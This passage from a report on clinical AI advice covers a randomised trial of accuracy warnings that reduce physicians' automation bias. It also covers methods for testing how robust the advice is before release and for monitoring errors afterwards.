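Another way to help clinicians is to show them which advice to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

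The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw warnings, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

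This result is encouraging because the trial randomised physicians to receive the same kind of flawed advice with or without a safeguard. For rough comparison, the errors in the earlier trial lowered the average reasoning score by 11.6 points. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't show that the warnings reversed two-thirds of that loss.

The overall score combines cases with correct and incorrect advice, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching errors. If all of it came from the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points, but physicians may also have trusted the correct advice more. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

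The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. Other LLMs may easily spot an error that researchers inserted into ChatGPT's advice but miss one that ChatGPT made itself, especially if they learned from similar texts. They would then give wrong advice a green light, which could make it more convincing. Averaging can also hide disagreement. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 10% average 65%, the same as three ratings of 65%, but the first set should worry a doctor more. Consulting three more models for every patient also costs money and sends the patient's details to more systems, possibly at other companies.

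### Testing the wording before release

A hospital can test whether a program's advice depends on how patients write. It would rewrite real messages with typos, a different tone, another dialect or a denied symptom, and count how often the advice changes. Changes towards less urgent care need particular attention. Clinicians also have to read the rewritten messages, since some rewrites will change the case enough to justify different advice.

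Rare failures take a very large number of tests to rule out. If a program has a probability p of failing dangerously on each message, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a useful approximation for the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n tests without a failure:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred tests without a dangerous failure show only that the rate of such failures is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such tests. Twenty rewrites of the same message don't count as 20 independent tests, because the program may get all of them right or wrong for the same reason.

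Clinicians' time is the main expense of testing. Physicians did thousands of readings for the MIT benchmark, and a hospital should repeat at least part of its testing whenever the company updates the model. An LLM can write the variations cheaply, but the Oxford trial's results with simulated patients showed that it can't replace real users. Testing before release should therefore include some people who describe symptoms by typing in their own words and then say what they would do.

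### Monitoring after release

Some failures appear only once the software is in use, for example when the mix of patients changes with the season. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording every case in which a person overrides the software and using patterns of disagreement to improve the system. These records take little effort to keep and can quickly reveal a problem, for example when nurses repeatedly raise the urgency the software gave to asthma messages.

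But overrides reveal only the errors that someone noticed. If a nurse accepts wrong advice, the log shows agreement, just as it does when the advice is right. Karraz and Shahin point out that when both the software and the clinician miss a disease, the incident is likely to be reported as a human oversight, with no mention of the software. A hospital therefore also has to take a random sample of cases in which nobody objected and find out what happened to those patients.

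Phoning a random sample of patients finds rare errors slowly. Suppose a program tells 10,000 patients to stay at home and 50 of them need urgent care. If staff phone 400 of the 10,000 at random, they can expect to find two of the 50. Phoning everyone would find more but might take as much work as the software saves. Hospitals can improve their chances of finding these errors by checking their own emergency admissions for patients whom the program had recently told to stay at home, though this requires linking records and protecting patients' privacy.

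A company whose chatbot advises people at home usually has no admission records to check. It could ask users the next day whether they got better or saw a doctor, which would cost little. However, the people harmed most would be the least likely to reply.
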